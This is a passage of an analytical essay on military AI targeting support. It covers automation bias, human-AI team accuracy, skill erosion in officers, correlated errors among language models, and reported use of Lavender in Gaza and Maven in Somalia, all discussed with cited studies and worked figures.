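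Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation, or showing the advice only when someone asks for it. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overtrust the most, so a military that lets users choose the interface may not get the safest one.

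Adding a second person to check a machine's advice helps less than one might expect. In a simulated cockpit, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events the automation had not reported. Both crew members were looking at the same screen, so neither had evidence the other lacked.

In the same experiment, participants who had received training on automation bias made fewer errors of commission, but no fewer errors of omission. That makes sense, because a trained person can treat each recommendation as a reminder to be careful, but has no such reminder when the machine gives no recommendation. To catch what the machine misses, someone has to search the data at regular intervals without waiting for an alarm, which takes staff time even when there is nothing to find.

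General warnings are easy to give, but they may discourage people from using good advice as well as bad. The Australian cadets had received such a warning and did not benefit from the correct labels. It would be more useful to tell officers where a particular system fails, for instance that it confuses two types of tank in snow, so that they know when to doubt it.

Showing the sources behind a recommendation can also change behaviour. In the Israeli experiment, more information removed the whole gap between how participants responded to human and machine advice. This is an improvement only if the machine's advice deserves more trust, since a wrong recommendation with three plausible sources may be more persuasive than one with none. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew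 little about AI. The designs that worked best got people to verify the answer independently.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools along these lines. A "reflection machine" asks users questions about their reasoning, and a "defeater" presents information that counts against the recommendation. The watch officer's screen might show, next to "probable hostile", that the aircraft is climbing and that an airliner is due to leave the same airfield. She could absorb that in seconds, provided the software had the timetable and somebody had designed it to check it.

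Full independent checks take longer, so armed forces have to decide where to use them. Suppose five recommendations in 100 are wrong and each check takes five minutes. Checking all 100 would take more than eight hours. If officers judge each case first and check only when they disagree with the software, they might disagree with four of the wrong recommendations and ten of the right ones. Those 14 checks would take 70 minutes and miss one error. But if the software's errors came from a mistaken intelligence report that the officers had also read, they might disagree with only one of the five wrong recommendations, and the other four would go unchecked. Headquarters could detect this problem by randomly checking a few of the recommendations that officers agree with.

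## The case that AI only assists officers

Defenders of military AI respond to worries about automation bias by saying that an officer still makes the decision. During the war with Iran in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. He said the software searched vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Five weeks later he told a Pentagon briefing, "Humans are always in the loop in this process," according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

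Supporters of this view argue that an officer still gives the order and that AI can also help her avoid mistakes. A computer does not get tired at the end of a night watch or panic when a gun jams and the ship heels over. It can compare a radar track with every airline timetable in the region before a sailor can find the right page. Computers and people also make some different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. If the software is wrong, the officer can reject its advice and be no worse off than without it. A force that adds such an adviser should therefore do at least as well as before.

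That last step is the most doubtful, because it assumes that hearing bad advice does not worsen an officer's judgment. The pilots who shut down the wrong engine could have rejected the automated checklist, but most did not.

Governments use the same premise. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both presidents wanted people involved in all military decisions that use AI. He said neither government wants a major operation to start "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Read literally, Bessent's sentence would allow a president to approve a campaign in which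 software picked every target. It also sets no minimum for what the person must know or how long they must have to think.

### Software that looks for reasons not to fire

Between 2006 and 2008, American and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to kill fewer civilians, but the number of incidents kept rising. The forces had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a genuine target. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, trace the failure to that assumption. In about half the incidents, the forces had mistaken civilians for legitimate targets, and rules that protect bystanders do not protect people who are themselves the intended target.

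In their CNA study, Lewis and Ilachinski divide these misidentifications into two kinds. In a misperception, a civilian looks or behaves like a threat. In a misassociation, soldiers have correct information about a real fighter but attach it to the wrong person or vehicle. The distinction matters because AI works best on narrow, well-defined problems. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of operations into 12 pathways to harm, so that developers can see which pathways software might block.

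Most of the systems described so far detect targets, but Lewis and Ilachinski want software that detects reasons to hold fire. Drone operators often zoom in just before they launch and lose sight of anyone approaching from the side, so an object detector could monitor the area around the target and raise an alert when someone enters it. Another program could compare the newest image with the one staff used to estimate civilian harm and flag changes, such as three more cars parked outside the building. Software could detect that the truck on the screen is not the one analysts were following an hour ago. It could also recognise a red cross on a roof, which Australian forces have tried in field experiments.

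Errors by this kind of software usually do less harm. An alert about a child who isn't there delays a strike, whereas a false "hostile" label can start one. The delay can still lead to deaths if the target is a real attacker. Omission errors are also possible, since an officer who is used to the alerts may take the absence of an alert as proof that a courtyard is empty.

The two analysts suggested that in the Kabul strike of August 2021, an alert about people in the courtyard, combined with an automatic pause, might have given the strike cell time to look again. American forces counted visits to suspicious places as evidence against a person, but had no matching procedure for visits that suggested the person was harmless. The analysts proposed software that checked the driver's stops against a list of aid organisations. It might have led the cell to question its mistaken view of him when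 he reached his employer's building, five and a half hours before the missile hit. The list would have had to be up to date, and the cell would have had to believe the software's warning.

Some misidentifications have simpler remedies than AI. At checkpoints in Afghanistan, soldiers shone green lasers at approaching cars as a warning. Some drivers took green to mean "go", and the soldiers fired on them when they did not stop. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend clearer signs and rumble strips.

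They also doubt that armed forces will build what they propose, because they have seen none that chooses equipment for how well it protects civilians. At least the alerts about people near a target would pose little technical difficulty, since a detector like Maven's could generate them. But the claim that AI could catch human misidentifications is mostly about software that armies could buy, so we can't assume it holds for the software they already have.

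### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, expect AI to make people more important in war. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) separates two parts of a decision, prediction and judgement. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data at hand, such as what kind of aircraft is making a radar echo. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. AI makes prediction easier, and they expect this to raise demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. With far more predictions available, armed forces will have to decide which ones to ask for and what to do about them.

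Deciding when to fire takes both prediction and judgement. The chance that a contact is hostile and the strength of the evidence are predictions. How bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss is a judgement, which radar data cannot settle. If a screen reads "hostile, 60 per cent", the watch officer still has to make that judgement. If it reads "hostile, engage", somebody has already made it, perhaps an engineer who set a threshold two years earlier. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe this as judgement specified in advance. They note that it lets one person's decision govern many cases and tends to move authority towards the top of an organisation.

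Their work only partly supports the claim that AI merely assists. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics. Where the goal is clear but data are sparse, they see a risk from automation and give targeting error as an example. They say people and machines should work together on intelligence and planning, but warn that people will have to put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the software. Lindsay told Georgia Tech that people must make "moral, ethical, and intellectual decisions in an incredibly confusing, fraught, scary situation".

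Good judgement may also remain scarce even as it becomes more valuable. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that wars may not provide the good data and clear judgement that AI needs. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an AI system will rarely have a user expert enough to audit its output. He adds that inexperienced leaders may defer to it more than veterans do. Cooper's assurance that a person decides does not cover how well placed that person is to do so.

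### When a pair does better than either member

Two judges together can outperform the better of them only if they make different mistakes and somebody can tell which one is right when they disagree. In the earlier example, the software is right on 90 contacts in 100, the officer is right on 80, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 72 contacts and they disagree on 26. The software is right in 18 of those disagreements.

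An officer who could always tell whether she or the software was right would bring the pair's score to 98, and one who tossed a coin would bring it to 85 on average. She can easily beat her own unaided score of 80, because she needs to settle only more than eight of the 26 disagreements correctly. She would have to settle more than 18 of them, or 69 per cent, to beat the software, and these are the cases where she and the software, both competent, drew different conclusions from the evidence.

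Now suppose she is wrong about all ten contacts the software gets wrong, and about ten others. The two then disagree only when the software is right, so the pair can never score more than 90, however wisely she chooses between their answers.

Experiments on real human-AI pairs fit this arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of scores. Pairs did better than people working alone, by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI help did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But pairs did worse, by 0.23, than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

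The shortfall was slightly larger (0.27) when participants had to choose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does when labeling a contact. For open-ended work such as writing, pairs outperformed their better member by 0.19, but there were so few results that the true difference could be zero.

The relative skill of the person and the AI made the most difference. The pair outperformed either alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the collection shows both effects, using the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy on their own and 90 per cent with the AI's help. When they judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right only 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent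 with the AI's help, still below the AI's 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

According to figures Bloomberg published in 2024, military image analysts were more accurate than Maven, just as the people identifying birds were more accurate than the AI. Better software could become more accurate than the analysts, just as the AI was more accurate than the people judging hotel reviews. Analysts using it would still be more accurate than analysts working alone, but some of their corrections to its output would be mistakes.

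The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better member of the pair working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. The 0.35 figure also comes from the small minority of experiments that tested the AI alone. Even so, the pattern matches that of the earlier analysis, which drew on largely separate research.

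In 2024, showing people the AI's explanation made no significant difference to how well the person and the AI did together. In the 2026 analysis, pairs had a larger advantage over unaided people when the AI gave explanations. They also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Both 2026 findings compare experiments that differ in many other ways, so the explanations and the division of labour may not have caused the better results.

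Very little of this evidence comes from soldiers, though some of it applies to war better than the rest. Comparing a human-AI team with whichever of the two does better alone matters less in war than in a hotel-booking firm, because few governments would let the software fire alone. To judge added risk, the team should be compared with people working without AI, and that comparison favours assistance. However, most of these experiments score accuracy, speed or quality, and an average score can improve while the more harmful kind of error becomes more common. The participants also faced no enemy trying to deceive them and did not risk losing a ship. Many were paid online workers, who gained less from AI in the 2026 analysis than other participants did, so trained officers might gain more. Results vary enormously between experiments, and a commander would be unwise to assume that her own headquarters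 would get the average result.

### A worked example

Invented figures can show what the officer's veto is worth. A force examines 900 harmless sites, along with some hostile ones. An officer working alone takes 5 per cent of the harmless sites for hostile and strikes 45 of them. The force then introduces software that examines every site first, and it strikes only those that the software flags and the officer approves. The number of harmless sites it strikes is:

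wrong strikes = N × m × [d + (1 − d) × q]

Here N is the number of harmless sites and m is the software's false-alarm rate, so N × m is the number of harmless sites the software flags. The officer approves a share d of these without examining the evidence independently. When she does check, she repeats the software's mistake with probability q. The part in square brackets is therefore the share of the software's false alarms that she approves.

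| | N | m | d | q | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 900 | – | – | – | 45 |
| Officer checks every flag, with independent mistakes | 900 | 5% | 0 | 5% | about 2 |
| Officer approves half the flags unchecked | 900 | 5% | 50% | 5% | about 24 |
| The same, and her checks tend to repeat the software's mistakes | 900 | 5% | 50% | 80% | about 41 |
| The same, with three times as many sites | 2,700 | 5% | 50% | 80% | about 122 |

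In the second row, assistance works as its defenders intend. The software is no more accurate than the officer, yet together they make about a twentieth of the wrong strikes, because a wrong strike requires both to be wrong about the same site. Her 5 per cent chance of repeating the software's mistake is her ordinary false-alarm rate. That chance could rise to about 80 per cent if she checked against the same old database entry that misled the software, or if the word "hostile" had already influenced how she read the picture.

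Even the fourth row is slightly better than the officer alone. Defenders of assistance are right that the force can't strike a larger share of harmless sites than she did, however carelessly she approves, as long as the software's false-alarm rate is no higher than hers. The number of harmless sites struck rises only when the force examines more sites. With independent checks on every flag, it could examine 20 times as many before it struck 45 harmless ones, whereas in the fourth row 11 per cent more would be enough.

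Requiring the officer and the software to agree also means that a mistake by either can let an attacker go. Suppose there are 100 hostile sites, and the officer misses 20 per cent of them and the software 10 per cent, again independently. Requiring agreement would then miss 28 sites on average, compared with 20 for the officer alone.

| Rule for striking | Hostile sites found, of 100 | Harmless sites struck, of 900 |
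|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80 | 45 |
| Software and officer must agree | 72 | about 2 |
| Software flags; officer approves half unchecked and checks the rest | 81 | about 24 |
| Either one is enough | 98 | about 88 |

Compared with the officer alone, full checking prevents about 43 wrong strikes but misses eight more hostile sites. That is a better result unless a miss is more than about five times as bad as a wrong strike, which a captain who remembers the Stark might believe. The third row shows why staff under pressure could persuade themselves to check less. Skipping half the checks raises the number of hostile sites found from 72 to 81, and the staff will hear about those extra targets long before they learn that 22 more harmless sites were struck.

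The formula gives every wrong strike the same weight, whether it hits an empty shed or a school. It omits targets that the officer finds herself, the lawyer and commander who may stop a strike later, and alerts of the kind Lewis and Ilachinski propose. It also treats the four quantities as independent, although an officer with three times as many sites to examine would probably approve more of them without checking. Nor does it include any change in her own skill over years of working with the software.

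### What reliance does to the officer

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) reject the assumption that AI only assists officers. They argue that AI "reconstitutes rather than augments" a commander's judgement, because it changes the conditions in which officers acquire and use it. Their model of judgement is *coup d'œil*, the Prussian general and theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see the decisive point. Officers develop this ability by repeatedly making their own decisions in uncertain conditions. An officer who has spent ten years approving a machine's decisions will have had much less of that practice.

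Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe three ways AI wears down this ability. The first is automation bias, which they regard as a habit that grows with each decision. The second is what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which officers who all use the same few models lose the differences of outlook that help a staff notice a surprise or a trick. The third is that designers build political choices into the software, where commanders can't see them, such as the threshold that sets the balance between killing civilians and missing fighters. On this third point they agree with Goldfarb and Lindsay about what happens, but are more alarmed by it.

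Their essay argues from theory and claims more than some of its evidence supports. They write that the benefit of combining people with AI disappears once operators stop verifying its output, but the 2024 meta-analysis they cite did not test this. They also say that people accept automated advice 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when it is plainly wrong, whereas the West Point cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12. Intuition is also not always worth protecting. The Russian gunners at the Dogger Bank judged their situation quickly, but they were wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can trust it only in fields with stable patterns and enough feedback to learn them, both of which war often lacks.

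The claim that people lose skills when a machine does the work has better support, although most of it comes from outside the military. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it to help doctors find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and the change appeared within months.

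AI can also stop people from learning a skill, which is closer to what worries Brittain-Hale and Soldaat. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17 per cent lower than them in a later exam that nobody could use a chatbot for. A third group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as pupils who had worked alone.

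Military planners may face the same temptation. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system that was used to build courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. Staff officers learn to judge plans partly by writing them, including bad ones that a superior harshly criticizes. A captain who has only chosen from a machine's list of options would be in much the same position as the pupils who used the ordinary chatbot.

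Other research concerns the effects of the software while people are using it. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports a study at the Wharton business school in which users of language models spent progressively less time checking the answers, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot affected users as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". Neither finding shows a lasting loss of ability, since the same people might do well without the chatbot. But even a temporary effect would be harmful in an officer who already expects an attack.

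Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon monitors such effects or tries to keep its users in practice. A former senior officer who had worked on AI in combat suggested the rush to deploy the models might be the reason. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of NATO's modernisation, said users must remain able to criticise what the software shows them.

Loss of skill would also distort any measurement of added risk. Suppose that after five years with the software, the officer's own false-alarm rate has risen from 5 to 10 per cent. If she still checks every flag, the force strikes four or five of the 900 harmless sites instead of two. If testers took the software away, she would strike 90 by herself. They would conclude that the software prevents 85 wrong strikes, up from 43 when it was new, even though the force now strikes twice as many harmless sites as it did then.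 A fair comparison needs figures from before the software arrived, or from a similar unit that never had it.

### Training and design that keep judgement in use

In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, accepts much of the objection. He agrees that AI redistributes the work of thinking and can erode the skills of people who rely on it. He adds, citing John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a machine that seldom fails.

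The formula shows that better software does more harm only where officers had been checking carefully and then mostly stop. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and an officer who checks every flag, the force makes about two wrong strikes. If developers cut the rate to 1 per cent and she responds by checking only one flag in ten, it makes about eight. But if she was already skipping half the checks, the same improvement reduces wrong strikes from 24 to eight, even if she then checks only one flag in ten.

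Pfaff wants armies to judge people, software and procedures together by how well they fit the situation they face, not to avoid AI or buy worse versions of it. Past accuracy is a reasonable guide for a program that identifies vehicles, but a poor one for a program that predicts an enemy's intentions or proposes plans, because a plan's outcome depends on luck as well as quality. For such cases he proposes asking whether the system presents the situation intelligibly, whether its explanations are plausible, and whether the staff revise their views when new information arrives.

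His monograph, *Fighting with Data* (2026), opens with an example in which software detects that a group of armoured vehicles in a valley has spread out oddly, too widely for defence and too irregularly for an attack. The software makes no recommendation. The soldiers think of two explanations, that the movement is a feint or that the vehicles are protecting something valuable such as air defences. They then direct the software to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation, and it updates its analysis as reports come in. The soldiers still do the thinking that gives them practice.

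The soldiers in the example risk making the same error as the crew of the Vincennes. They ask for indicators consistent with their own ideas, and in a busy valley they will probably find some. It would be safer to ask for indicators that should be present if both ideas were wrong. Pfaff's measures of fit are also still proposals, and he offers no trial showing that staffs who use them make fewer errors.

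Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are pessimistic, but they also hope that training will help. They want commanders to write down the reasoning behind their decisions so others can examine it later. They also want officers to practise arguing against the machine's assessment and to keep a way of working without computers. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) propose using AI itself to train judgement, by generating opponents who adapt to what a young officer does. This could give officers hundreds of decisions with prompt feedback, which real wars rarely provide. The lessons will be only as good as the simulated enemy, and Garinet and Murphy call for continuing evaluation.

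How a headquarters divides the work may matter as much as how it trains people. In most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person and the AI both judged the whole case, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. A strike cell could use software to check the edges of the picture for children while the analysts concentrate on identifying the driver. The analysts would keep practising the harder judgement, and neither they nor the software would be correcting the other's answer to the same question. This arrangement would also best suit the kind of software Lewis and Ilachinski propose.

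The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after years without it, because an enemy might disable the satellites that ships had come to depend on. Regular watches without the AI would similarly help officers stay able to identify attackers by themselves. These watches would take up time that ships and headquarters adopted the software to save, and crews would have to do them in exercises, where a mistake would not kill anyone. Each watch would also add to a record of how often unaided officers raise false alarms and miss attackers. Armed forces seldom keep such records now.

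## Speed, volume and the same error repeated

A force can make fewer mistakes per decision and still do more harm, because it makes more decisions. In the worked example, tripling the number of sites raised wrong strikes from 45 for the officer alone to about 122, although the error rate was slightly lower. A force that judges ten times as many contacts has to cut its error rate by 90 per cent to keep the number of errors the same.

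The extra contacts are also likely to be harder to judge. Staff normally start with the targets they have the best evidence for, so a longer list adds weaker cases. Suppose software finds 90 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Earlier intelligence pointed to the first 1,000 contacts, and 200 of them are hostile. The software flags 188, of which eight are harmless. Of the next 9,000 contacts, only 180 are hostile, and the software flags about 250, of which 88 are harmless. The software's error rates are the same for both batches, but the share of its flags that are wrong has risen from 4 to 35 per cent. An officer who learned to trust the software on the first batch will therefore rely on it too much when judging the later contacts.

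### How much faster

In the best-known example of the labour saved, a cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Kahn and colleagues describe the result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but the reduction was in staff.

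Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people made them all, it would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each, compared with two hours for a cell of 2,000. The larger cell would spend much of that time moving data between systems, so the time spent checking would fall by less than a hundredfold. Still, General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, and a cell can become more efficient without becoming more accurate.

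According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, so the first day was exceptional, and planners had presumably prepared many of its targets in advance. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

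Counts of targets struck don't show how many strikes were mistakes. The White House called all 13,000 targets legitimate, while journalists documented the destruction of civilian buildings. If only 1 per cent were misidentified, that would be 130 mistaken strikes in just over five weeks.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent time pressure, which comes from the enemy, from induced time pressure, which comes from headquarters. The pressure is inherent when a watch officer has three minutes because an aircraft is coming towards her. Factories don't move, and the White House count included 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Commanders may have good reasons to hit such targets quickly, such as stopping the enemy from rebuilding, but they are choosing to give their analysts less time.

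### One fault in many units

If 100 officers in different units each judge one harmless building, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for an enemy headquarters, about five will be wrong on average. The chance that 20 or more will be wrong is less than one in a million. If all 100 instead follow the same software, and it has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that makes it misidentify every building of this type, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them will be wrong and a 5 per cent chance that all of them will be.

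The average is five mistakes in both cases, so sharing software doesn't by itself add to the expected number of errors, but it does make disasters more likely. A navy that wrongly attacks one aircraft can apologise and pay compensation, but one that attacks dozens in a morning may start a war. Shared software also makes it less likely that a neighbouring unit will disagree. On the day of the Vincennes shootdown, the crew of the Sides read the aircraft's climb correctly from their own radar. If both ships had relied on one faulty fused track, the Sides would have had no separate reading of the climb.

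Armed forces were exposed to shared faults before they had AI. Every Patriot battery running the same criteria in 2003 could have made the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew, and a single wrong intelligence warning can mislead a whole fleet. But the number of people using one system has grown. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, projecting from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. One outdated record, the suspected cause of the Minab strike, can mislead any user who queries it.

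Developers can fix a shared fault for every user once someone notices it, as with the detectors retrained for Ukraine. During Scarlet Dragon, soldiers saw an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing that made such repairs routine. The soldiers could see that fault, but one that produces plausible answers may reach every unit and remain uncorrected.

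### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models might protect against repeated errors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for its language models, and said this would not happen again. A second vendor gives the department a backup if it loses the first, but it protects less against error if the two companies' models are often wrong about the same things.

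Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge whether statements were true, and counted how often two models both accepted the same false one. This rate depends on how often each model accepts a false statement, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

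The correlation is 0 if the models' errors are independent. If the two models have the same error rate, it is 1 when they are always wrong on the same statements. If each model accepts 10 per cent of false statements and their errors are independent, 1 per cent would get past both. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families, using one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With those correlations, 4.2 and 3.3 per cent of false statements would get past both. A second model from a different family would then stop about two-thirds of the false statements that the first accepted, while a model with independent errors would stop nine-tenths.

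In the actual tests, changing family made even less difference. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of the false statements, compared with 8.9 per cent for two models from different families. A second way of reading the models' internal activity gave 8.4 and 8.9 per cent, so mixing families was slightly worse. Individual models' error rates varied so much that choosing an accurate checker mattered more than choosing one from a different family. When Gorbett and colleagues looked at the models' written answers instead, up to 37 per cent of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

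Some of their models were small. Better models would make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may overlap more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice.

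Taking a vote among models does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but those that failed mostly chose the same plausible wrong option. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. Some of these failures could be due to errors in the answer key, and the effect disappeared on a multiple-choice science test.

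People also share mistakes, though perhaps fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Other research, using different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so the comparison is rough. The models tested were also older ones.

These tests used school-style questions and forecasts, not intelligence reports, and their results don't apply to image detectors. They are still a reason for a headquarters not to treat agreement among three language models as three independent reports. Such agreement is more like what the officers on the Vincennes heard when several colleagues repeated one reading of the altitude.

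### Lavender

One fierce argument about speed concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on the program, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army knew that about 10 per cent of the program's markings were errors, and that the program sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man.

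That check could catch one of the software's mistakes only if the software had marked a woman. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. These mistakes could have caused fewer deaths than that, because the army did not attack everyone it marked, or more, because it often attacked men at home with their families.

The Israel Defense Forces deny this account. The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that nobody may treat a person's inclusion in it as sufficient grounds for an attack. By its account, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, another officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. In an earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

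Much of the denial concerns rules, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if staff skipped checks that the rules required. The denial that the software made predictions is harder to reconcile with other evidence. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, cites three people familiar with the systems who said Lavender scored how likely each person was to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing address or phone number.

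The Post also reported longer checks than +972 had, with analysts taking between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, a related system that mainly proposed buildings and other physical targets. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in arguing that reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

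The Post's reporting supports the second half of that argument better than the first. Two people told the Post that the army used to require two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at times the target only had to be male, which matches what +972's officer said. Checks probably varied a great deal between units and from week to week.

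If so, commanders' decisions did most to determine how many errors got through. Commanders decided how much confirmation to require. Amoroso and colleagues quote an officer from +972's reporting who said staff felt judged by the number of targets they produced. Commanders also decided how many bystanders they would accept killing. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a senior militant. According to soldiers' testimonies collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, the limit in the Gaza war was about 15 for a junior militant. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and follows the law.

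The software itself increased the number of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel and that the machine produced 100 a day. By 2 November 2023 the IDF said the Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets, or roughly 450 a day. Checks longer than 20 seconds were still possible at this pace. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. Working eight hours a day each, they would have had about five hours of staff time per target, though they also had other work, and Lavender's list of people was additional to these targets.

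How much harm the software added depends on what Israel would have done without it. The Post's sources said that the stock of targets ran low and that the Gospel let the bombing continue without interruption. Without the Gospel, commanders might have bombed less, or they might have kept up the pace with weaker intelligence, in which case the AI could have reduced harm. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that finding targets faster shortens a war and so saves lives. The war in Gaza was then in its fourteenth month, although nobody knows how long it would have lasted without the software.

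The IDF says the tools reduce errors, but its statement gives no error rate for analysts with or without them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes the use of AI there as "more about speed than accuracy". Mimran, who thinks Western armies must adopt such tools, called them a game-changer for pace but doubted they were one for quality.

### Somalia before and after Maven

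American strikes in Somalia allow something closer to a comparison, because outsiders have counted them since before the software arrived. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, compared the two years before Maven's introduction in December 2017 with the two years after. Its analysis, by Shabibi, also appeared in The Intercept. The counts below come from a summary of the Intercept version, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

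| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

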